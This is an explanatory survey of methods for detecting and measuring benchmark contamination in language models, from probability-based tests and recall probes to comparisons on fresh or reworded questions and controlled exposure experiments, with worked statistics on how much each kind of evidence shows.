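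*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which needs no reference set. CoDeC measures the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark item on its own, and then again with another item from the same benchmark before it. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the extra item usually raises the probability, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little new information and may disrupt memorised sequences. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose probability falls.

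Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%. In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC distinguished training datasets from unseen ones with a dataset-level AUC of 99.9%. The unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so differences in date may have helped here too. In a second experiment without this weakness, fine-tuning a model on a dataset always raised the dataset's score above 90%, whether the data was old or new.

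A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test questions leaked. Fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions also gave it a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues consider this useful, because training on close imitations of a benchmark can inflate benchmark scores too. But CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish a leaked test set from legitimate training on the benchmark's training portion.

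### How these methods performed on realistic audits

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models whose developers had documented their training data. The study used each method to determine whether a model had trained on a particular portion of a dataset. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. The table breaks down the correct results by method.

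| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc variant | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on GSM8K, MMLU and DROP | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, on two sets of exam questions | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, on their post-training data | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

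CoDeC scores between 60% and 80% count as inconclusive, and the table treats them as errors.

Even some of the better figures are less impressive than they look. OLMo 2 was trained on the training portion of GSM8K but, according to its documentation, not on the other five portions in the test. An auditor who always answered "not trained on" would have been right 15 times out of 18, more often than either dataset inference or CoDeC.

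Dataset inference failed mainly because it lacked a suitable reference set. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test portion as the reference for its training portion, and the method flagged the training portions of MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of OLMo 2. This was probably because the two portions differ in difficulty or style, the same problem that a date gap causes. Some of these flags may have been correct by accident, since copies of the questions could have entered OLMo 2's web text without appearing in its documentation.

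The method also missed real training data. The seven medical models had trained on the training portions of two sets of medical exam questions, but it detected only four of the 14 cases. It detected none for MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

The post-hoc variant failed because most benchmarks contain too little text to train a good generator. With only 2,000 texts, the generator wrote such poor imitations that a classifier could easily tell them from real text without using the audited model (AUC between 0.78 and 0.90). These differences in writing hid any sign that the model had been trained on the real text. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile, that AUC fell to about 0.55 and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

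CoDeC could not distinguish the training portion of a dataset from the held-out portion. For every Pythia model, it flagged both portions of every part of the Pile, so it was right exactly half the time. This fits the earlier MMLU result, where training on some questions raised the score on others. CoDeC can still be useful for comparing many models on one benchmark, because a model with a far higher CoDeC score than the rest deserves a closer look.

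Zarzecki and colleagues also applied dataset inference and CoDeC to three families of open-weight models with undisclosed training data (Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2). Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training portion for every family except Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that portion. This inference is shaky because dataset inference had just missed most of the medical training data.

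### Asking the model to complete or guess test questions

Methods that use only generated text mostly look for memorised wording. In guided completion, which Golchin and Surdeanu introduced in 2023, the auditor gives the model the start of a benchmark item and asks for the rest. The instructions can name the benchmark to help the model recall it. GPT-4 then judges how closely the completion matches the original. A close match is hard to explain without exposure if the question is long and unusual, but it proves little if the question is short and has a predictable ending.

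Deng and colleagues proposed a similar probe for multiple-choice questions, in which the auditor hides a wrong option and asks the model to supply it. A capable model can work out the right answer, but a wrong option is largely the question writer's choice. Some wrong options are still easy to guess. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and lists Canberra, Sydney and Perth, many people would guess Melbourne as the fourth option. The probe is therefore more informative when the hidden option is an arbitrary number or an odd phrase.

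Lau and colleagues object that such methods depend on how well a model follows the instructions. A model may have memorised a question and still fail the exercise. Their own method, from November 2026, adapts CoDeC's idea to models that return only text:

1. For each text in the dataset, the auditor finds the three most similar other texts and takes 100 tokens from each as context.
2. The auditor picks 16 positions in the text, choosing tokens that also occur in the context in the same order.
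3. At each position, the auditor gives the model the text up to that point and asks for the next token, once with the context in front and once without.
4. The auditor counts the positions where the context turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and those where it turned a right prediction into a wrong one. The score is the second count's share of all these changes.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the idea with two patents and a small Pythia model. For a patent in the model's training data, context corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, which gives a score of 11/13, or 85%. For a patent from 2025, context corrected 10 and spoiled 1, which gives a score of 1/11, or 9%.

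Context changes the model's prediction at only about one position in ten, so an auditor who picks positions at random wastes most of the queries. Targeted selection reached the same accuracy with about a third as many queries. An audit of 100 texts takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. Three other methods that need only generated text scored between 0.56 and 0.73, while CoDeC, which needs token probabilities, scored 0.96. As in the CoDeC evaluation, the unseen datasets were newer than the training data. Lau and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a difference in subject or date would not explain why helpful context makes predictions worse, but they acknowledge that the date gap may still have affected the results.

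The method did not give reliable results on the five frontier models that Lau and colleagues tested: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Given a text without context, the two Claude models answered as an assistant 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. On the other three, datasets the models had probably trained on scored about the same as datasets from 2026. MMLU is one of the most widely copied benchmarks on the web, but it scored no higher than the 2026 datasets on any of the five models.

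Part of the problem may be that the models already predict most tokens correctly. The context then has few mistakes to correct, and the score depends on only a few positions. The method also requires the provider to let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this option for newer models.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

An auditor who already knows the answers can instead question a model about specific items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports such an audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software, which engineers selected from the larger SWE-bench. A model is given the bug report and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. The reference answer is the developers' own fix, which is public on GitHub.

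OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model had evidently retained some information about the later software, which could help it pass the tests.

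OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's number, the bug report, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out details, and could change its instructions after each reply or write the opening words of a model's reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples before publication.

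All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. The published examples vary in strength:

| Model | What the question revealed | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task number and part of the fault report's title | The file, the function and the two lines of code that the repair added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task number and a short description of the repair | The file, the function, a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it |
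| Gemini 3 Flash | The task number | The substance of the fault report and the complete repair, with line numbers |

The Gemini example is the most convincing. A task number contains no information about the fault, so the model must have learned the connection from its training data. The line numbers are also arbitrary, so the model could not have worked them out through programming skill.

The GPT-5.2 example is weaker. The bug report's title says that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, which more or less describes the fix. A good programmer who knew the software could guess the rest. OpenAI describes the reply as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines at the start of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. There, they would reject some valid logins.

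The Claude example proves that the model had seen the software's code, but not necessarily the repair. The comment and code it quoted are the lines that the repair deleted. These lines were in the public source code before the repair, so a model could know them from an older copy. This would still give it some advantage, but less than knowing the solution.

OpenAI did not publish the number of contaminated tasks, so the audit cannot show how much of any model's score came from contamination. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier and stopped reporting scores on it. Contamination was one reason, and another was a separate review of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, in which engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe found fewer and milder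 cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### Why recall is stronger evidence than a high score

A model may score highly on a benchmark simply because it is good at the task, but ability does not explain why it knows an arbitrary detail, such as a line number. The following table shows how much this difference matters. It assumes that, before the auditor tested the model, there was a 50% chance that an item was in the training data. All the probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

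| Observation | Probability if the item was in the training data | Probability if it was not | Resulting chance that it was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves the item | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The model reproduces an arbitrary detail | 20% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| The model fails to reproduce the detail | 80% | 99.99% | 44% |

Solving the item barely changes the estimate, because a strong model would probably have solved it anyway. Reproducing the detail almost settles the question.

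This holds only if the detail is hard to guess. OpenAI's setup allowed up to 15 turns for each of 500 tasks, or 7,500 per model. With that many attempts, a model will sometimes guess a likely function name or an obvious repair. Auditors should look for details such as odd wording, arbitrary names or line numbers, and check that their own questions did not supply them. They could also run the same probe on tasks newer than the model to see how often it produces convincing details by chance.

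### Why a failure to detect a leak proves little

The last row of the table shows what happens when a model fails to reproduce details from an item. If models reproduce details from only a fifth of the items they trained on, this failure lowers the chance of exposure only from 50% to 44%. The true rate is unknown for commercial models, but it is probably low for text that a model processed only once. Developers also use post-training that makes models less likely to recite their training data. A model may also fail because it trained on a paraphrase or because the auditor did not find the right prompt. An open model from DeepSeek reproduced no GPQA questions in the test described earlier, but its training data may still have contained some.

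Researchers sometimes treat passing these tests as evidence enough that a model is uncontaminated. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, needed uncontaminated models to test whether rewriting benchmark questions removes the advantage of having trained on them. They screened 14 models with Min-K%, the order test and the option-guessing probe, and kept the 10 that passed all three on five benchmarks. This was more careful than assuming that the models were clean, but all three methods can miss contamination. Min-K% performs close to chance on text that a model has processed only once, the order test misses questions scattered through the training data, and the option-guessing probe detects only strong memorisation. Some of the 10 models may well have trained on questions from older benchmarks such as MMLU. One of the five benchmarks is safer, because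 it came out in December 2024 and asks about invented people and places.

### Detection after further training

Later training could hide the signs that a benchmark leaked into the pretraining data. Lau and colleagues tested this on open models that were further trained on example answers, and in some cases also on pairs of better and worse answers. Their method worked as well as it did before this training, or slightly better, on every model except the larger OLMo, where the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to leave most of the evidence intact, at least in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

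Much less is known about models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Lau and colleagues did not test any whose training data is known, and OpenAI deliberately left reasoning models out of its probe. Contamination is probably harder to detect in these models. A benchmark that leaks into reinforcement learning, as ZebraLogic did with Olmo 3, may leave little of its wording in the model, and almost every method above depends on wording. Many reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor cannot easily get them to continue a given text.

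But the reasoning can also be useful evidence. GPT-5.2's recollection of "edit_only" appeared in its reasoning, which OpenAI could read because it had built the model. Outside auditors can use such evidence only if the developer lets them see the reasoning.

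## Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed questions

Evaluators can test whether training on a benchmark's questions raised a model's score by comparing its score on questions it may have seen with its score on similar questions it cannot have seen. If the two sets would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither, a score on the first set that is higher by more than chance would explain suggests that exposure raised it. Estimated performance gain uses the same reasoning but needs a corpus to decide which questions count as exposed. Comparing two question sets requires only the model's answers, so outsiders can do it with any commercial model.

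The hard part is finding suitable unseen questions. Evaluators have used four kinds of comparison, each with its own assumption.

| Comparison set | What must be true for the gap to measure leakage |
|---|---|
| New questions that imitate the old ones | The new questions are as hard for the model as the old ones |
| Questions first published after the training cutoff | Questions have not become harder or easier over time, and the stated cutoff is correct |
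| The old questions in new words | Rewording removes the benefit of having seen the original but changes neither the difficulty nor the right answer |
| Another benchmark for the same ability | Without leakage, the model's two scores would be related in the same way as other models' scores |

### What a five-point gap can show

Suppose a model answers 85% of 500 old questions and 80% of 500 new ones correctly. The gap is 5 points, and its standard error is

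√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

The 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.4, or about 0.3 to 9.7 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the observed gap, but the true gap could be anything from negligible to almost twice as large as the observed one. With 5,000 questions in each set, the interval would narrow to 3.5–6.5 points.

More questions would not identify the cause, however. Several things besides leakage could produce the gap:

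- The new questions may be harder, for example because they take more steps to solve.
- The new answer key may contain more mistakes. If 3% of the new answers and 1% of the old ones are wrong, that alone could account for about two of the five points.
- The new questions may involve events or terms from after the model's training.
- The developer may have trained the model on many similar questions, or released whichever version scored best on the old benchmark.
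- The evaluator may have tested many models. Among 20 uncontaminated models, there is a 40% chance that at least one scores significantly lower on the new questions, if the results are independent.

The same factors can hide a leak. If the new questions are 5 points easier, a model that gained 5 points from leaked questions will score the same on both sets.

### Newly written twins of GSM8K

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new benchmark designed to closely match GSM8K. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, aiming for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K. A second person then solved each problem, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed. The team audited the rest and selected problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers,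 which left 1,205.

The team checked the match in several ways. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both sets. These checks are reassuring but not very sensitive. The solving rates varied so much that GSM1k could still be slightly harder, and the two old models are too weak to solve many problems in either set.

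In mid-2024, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or none. For a model that solves about 70% of each set, the margin of error on the gap is 3.6 points, so chance does not explain the largest gaps.

Leakage probably explains some of these gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the abstract labels this figure r²). But the Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned the text a high probability and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. One Mistral-based model had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers also trained on data resembling the benchmark or used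 its scores to choose between versions of a model. Braun adds that GSM1k may be harder in some way that its makers did not control for.

The lack of a gap is also ambiguous, because the leading developers may have kept GSM8K out of their training data, or their models may be good enough to solve new problems even if they trained on it. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model.

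These results are dated. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in 2024, which left little room for a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores. GSM1k was also due for release by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have been trained on both sets.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Evaluators can sort existing questions by date instead of writing new matching questions. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does this for programming, and regularly adds new problems so that each model can be tested on problems published after its training cutoff. The paper reports signs of contamination and possible overfitting to HumanEval. GPT-4's results on Codeforces are an extreme example of a difference between old and recent problems.

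Recent studies of newer models have mostly found no such drop. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings. The table gives average scores out of 100 for findings published before and after each model's cutoff (June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5).

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
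| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Scores are higher on the older findings in three of the six comparisons and on the newer ones in the other three. But the study has only 40 tasks, or about seven per cell for each model, so it could easily have missed a gain of several points.

*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, compared 15 models in the same way. Fourteen did at least as well on questions whose sources postdate their training cutoffs as on older ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did about 2 points worse. The researchers conclude that contamination during pretraining is unlikely to explain the scores. But the newer questions may be easier, which would hide a gain from leakage. The newest models also have very few post-cutoff questions, with only three for GPT-5.4.

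*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74.4% of forecasts for earlier periods and 72.8% for later ones, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). The paper notes that this interval covers only the observed difference. The periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the true effect of contamination could lie outside the interval.

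A large gap can also arise without any leaked test questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, some about events before the models' cutoffs. Accuracy on those questions was up to 26 points higher because the models had learned the outcomes. Counting only later events reduced the lead of commercial cloud models over locally run ones from 35.8% to 8.9%. Searching for the questions themselves would not have revealed why the scores were misleading.

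A date split compares average scores, so it can also miss a leak that affects only a few tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a run in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro followed an instruction that appeared nowhere in its task and submitted a value that the hidden test accepted. This suggests that the model had seen some version of the task, but one run cannot show how much that raised its overall score.

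### The same questions in different words

Evaluators can also reword the old questions. A model that has memorised an answer along with its question should do worse when the wording changes.

*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) applied this test to ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, by replacing every name and category (for example, "animal" became "angel"). The small model Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the changed puzzles, which the researchers took as a sign of contamination. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a plain prompt rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. Contamination cannot explain a rise, so something else about the puzzles or the test must have changed, and that could have affected Falcon's score too.

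Sun and colleagues tested how well rewording works when contamination is known. They fine-tuned 10 models on each of five benchmarks and compared 20 ways of changing the questions, using two measures:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which the model, before contamination, gets the same result (right or wrong) on the original and changed versions.
- **Resistance** is the share of changed questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination.

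The table shows some results for MMLU, with the benchmark mixed into 20,000 ordinary training examples.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms for some words | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Several changes at once, including extra wrong options | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about the same facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

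Light rewording hardly reduces the effect of contamination, which changed the result on about 12% of the original questions and 11% of those reworded with synonyms. Larger changes removed more of the effect, but the new questions no longer measured the same thing. For example, rewording a question about the voting age limited it to the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant on every benchmark than leaving the questions unchanged. Translation into Chinese worked well on RepliQA, the benchmark about invented people and places, raising resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 with a fidelity of 0.962. But a model that scores equally well on reworded questions may still be contaminated, and a lower score may mean the reworded questions are harder.

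### Correcting for difficulty with other models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, dealt with differences in difficulty by using other models as a yardstick. Their method has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a reference benchmark, which can be a reworded version of the original, a set of machine-written questions like it, or another benchmark for the same ability.
2. A group of reference models takes both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20.
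3. A smooth curve through their results predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the reference one.
4. The suspect model takes both tests. The estimated effect is its actual score on the original minus the predicted score, and repeated resampling of the models and questions shows how uncertain the estimate is.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Reference models at that level score about 37% on the original, but this model scores 72%, so the estimated effect is 35 points. Comparing 72% with 60% directly would give only 12 points, because the original is harder.

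Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. With machine-written reference questions, it detected 98% of the contaminated models, and its estimates closely followed the true effects (r² = 0.94). On public models from 2023 and 2024, it estimated an excess of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K (one-sided 95% lower bound: 4.5) and 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge (lower bound: 3.2).

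The correction assumes that, without leakage, the suspect model would follow the same curve as the others. This can fail if the model has an unusual mix of strengths. Phi-2, a small model trained with a focus on reasoning, had an estimated excess of 36 points on GSM8K when the reference benchmark was MathQA. On GSM8K a model can write out its reasoning, whereas on MathQA it must choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore suspect the difference in format caused much of the excess. If the reference models are contaminated too, the method measures only how much more the suspect model gained from contamination than they did.

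Dekoninck and colleagues also define contamination as inflated performance that does not carry over to the reference benchmark, whatever its cause. Choosing a model version by its GSM8K score would count as contamination, even if no GSM8K question was in the training data. A positive result is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but it does not prove that test questions leaked into the training data. The test can also miss a leak, because training on semantic duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions of the same kind.

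### Practice on the type of task

Newer models may also score higher because they have had more practice with the type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this explanation on 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. They fitted the equation

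accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the level at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ, the newer models' average lead at equal computation, was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both benchmarks. Older models improved greatly and newer ones improved little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

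Fine-tuning only some of the older models on the task data recreated the lead, at 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of them on it reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment is the strongest evidence against leakage as the main cause. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without listing the options. For MMLU, they list the options and have the model pick one. The table shows the newer models' lead in each format.

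| Benchmark | Options not listed | Options listed | Options listed, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Newer models led only when they had to choose from a list of options. Memorising more answers should have given them a lead in both formats, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that they had become better at multiple-choice tests. Leaked quiz pages often list the options too, so memorised answers might be easier to retrieve in that format. This explanation is less likely because the effect would have to occur on all three benchmarks, and fine-tuning on other questions would have to remove it.

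The study explains the average lead of newer models over older ones, but individual models may still have gained from leaks. A leak that helped both groups equally would not appear in θ. Practice with the task also does not explain a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k well, since it should help with both. Developers usually regard such practice as legitimate, but it can make a rise in a benchmark score overstate how much a model's knowledge or reasoning has improved.

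### Experiments that assign exposure

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching questions by choosing which models are trained on the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and the models had to write full solutions.

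With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies it jumped to nearly the maximum. Even a single copy made the test text much more predictable for the models, so contamination can affect a model's probabilities without raising its score. For any given number of copies, predictability increased more for the larger models.

The gain also depended on the length of the solution. To recite a memorised solution, a model has to get every token right. If it gets each token right with a probability of 99%, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. The largest model in the experiment had trained on 316 copies. When the researchers raised its sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which made its choice of tokens more random, its accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly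 100% on 400-token ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, length hardly mattered for heavily contaminated models.

The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Accuracy was then at most 0.04%, which shows that these models had only memorised the solutions. But models this small can solve hardly any MATH problems on their own, so they had little ability to generalise. Larger models might learn a method from the same leaked solutions.

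*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) controlled which individual questions much larger models were trained on. Each of its 2,048 database and programming tasks has a key and four possible values. Only a private list shows which value belongs to which key, so a model without access to the list can only guess. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one version of the model had therefore been trained on the answer and the other had not. The table shows the effect of exposure in percentage points.

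| Model and tasks | Accuracy without exposure | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed fields or functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All the gains are statistically significant or have 95% intervals above zero. Each task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gains. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, but it left the key and the correct value unchanged. A model could still look up the answer by its key, so this test is easier than recognising a paraphrased mathematics problem.

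### How far these effects carry over to real training

Neither experiment gives a correction that evaluators can apply to a commercial model's score. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the MATH test, at about 1.4 million tokens each, made up 2% of its data. Reaching the same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 86,000 copies. Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text, so the true threshold is probably far lower, but nobody knows by how much. It may also be lower for multiple-choice tests, where a model has to remember only a short answer.

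Longer training on new text can weaken the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text as in the main experiment. This made the test solutions more predictable for clean models but less predictable for contaminated ones. Commercial developers also train for a long time, so a few copies of a test early in pretraining may matter little by the end.

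Post-training can increase or reduce the effect of contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training set, those already trained on more than 10 copies of the test set became worse at predicting its solutions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Qwen2.5 models. Further pretraining on other text almost closed the gap between contaminated and clean versions, but post-training widened it again, usually to more than 2 points and to 4 points for the smallest model. The Qwen models were exposed to the test questions during continued pretraining rather than in their first training run, which may explain the difference.

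LeakScale is closer to a leak in post-training. The adapters saw each answer 64 times, 32 in each of two formats. If a model either remembers an answer or guesses among the four options, a rise from 25% to 35.7% means it remembered about 14% of the answers, and the smallest gain means it remembered about 4%. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength and chose different sampling temperatures, so the sizes of the gains depend partly on these settings. Singh describes the gains as effects of a controlled post-training procedure, not of ordinary leaks from the web.

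On a real benchmark, a model can also solve some questions without remembering them, which reduces the possible gain from exposure. The experiments show that exposure can raise scores and suggest that repeated or late exposure is the greater risk. A few copies of long solutions in a huge pretraining corpus may have no measurable effect.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to rank the models reliably. If leakage were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks that keep their questions private should take longer to saturate. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation, and public and private benchmarks did not differ significantly.

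This is weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference, because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from 7% to 93%. The study also measured only how closely scores were bunched at one point in time, so it cannot show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

The saturation index depends strongly on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues divide the difference between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get R, then calculate the index as exp(−R²). To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they compute the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the top five scores on a 1,000-question test range from 86% to 90%. The standard error is then 8.2 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.79, which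 counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the index almost zero. When the researchers made that change for all 60 benchmarks, the benchmarks' order stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about leakage, because the saturation index depends on the differences between the top five models' scores. If a leak raised all five scores by about 10 points, those differences would stay about the same. A public benchmark could therefore have badly inflated scores and the same saturation index as a private one.

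Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. The effect of age has several possible explanations, including leakage, practice with the task and real improvement, and the researchers say they cannot identify the cause. Saturation on private benchmarks suggests that scores can converge without leaked questions, but it does not show how much leakage contributed to the rise in scores on public benchmarks.
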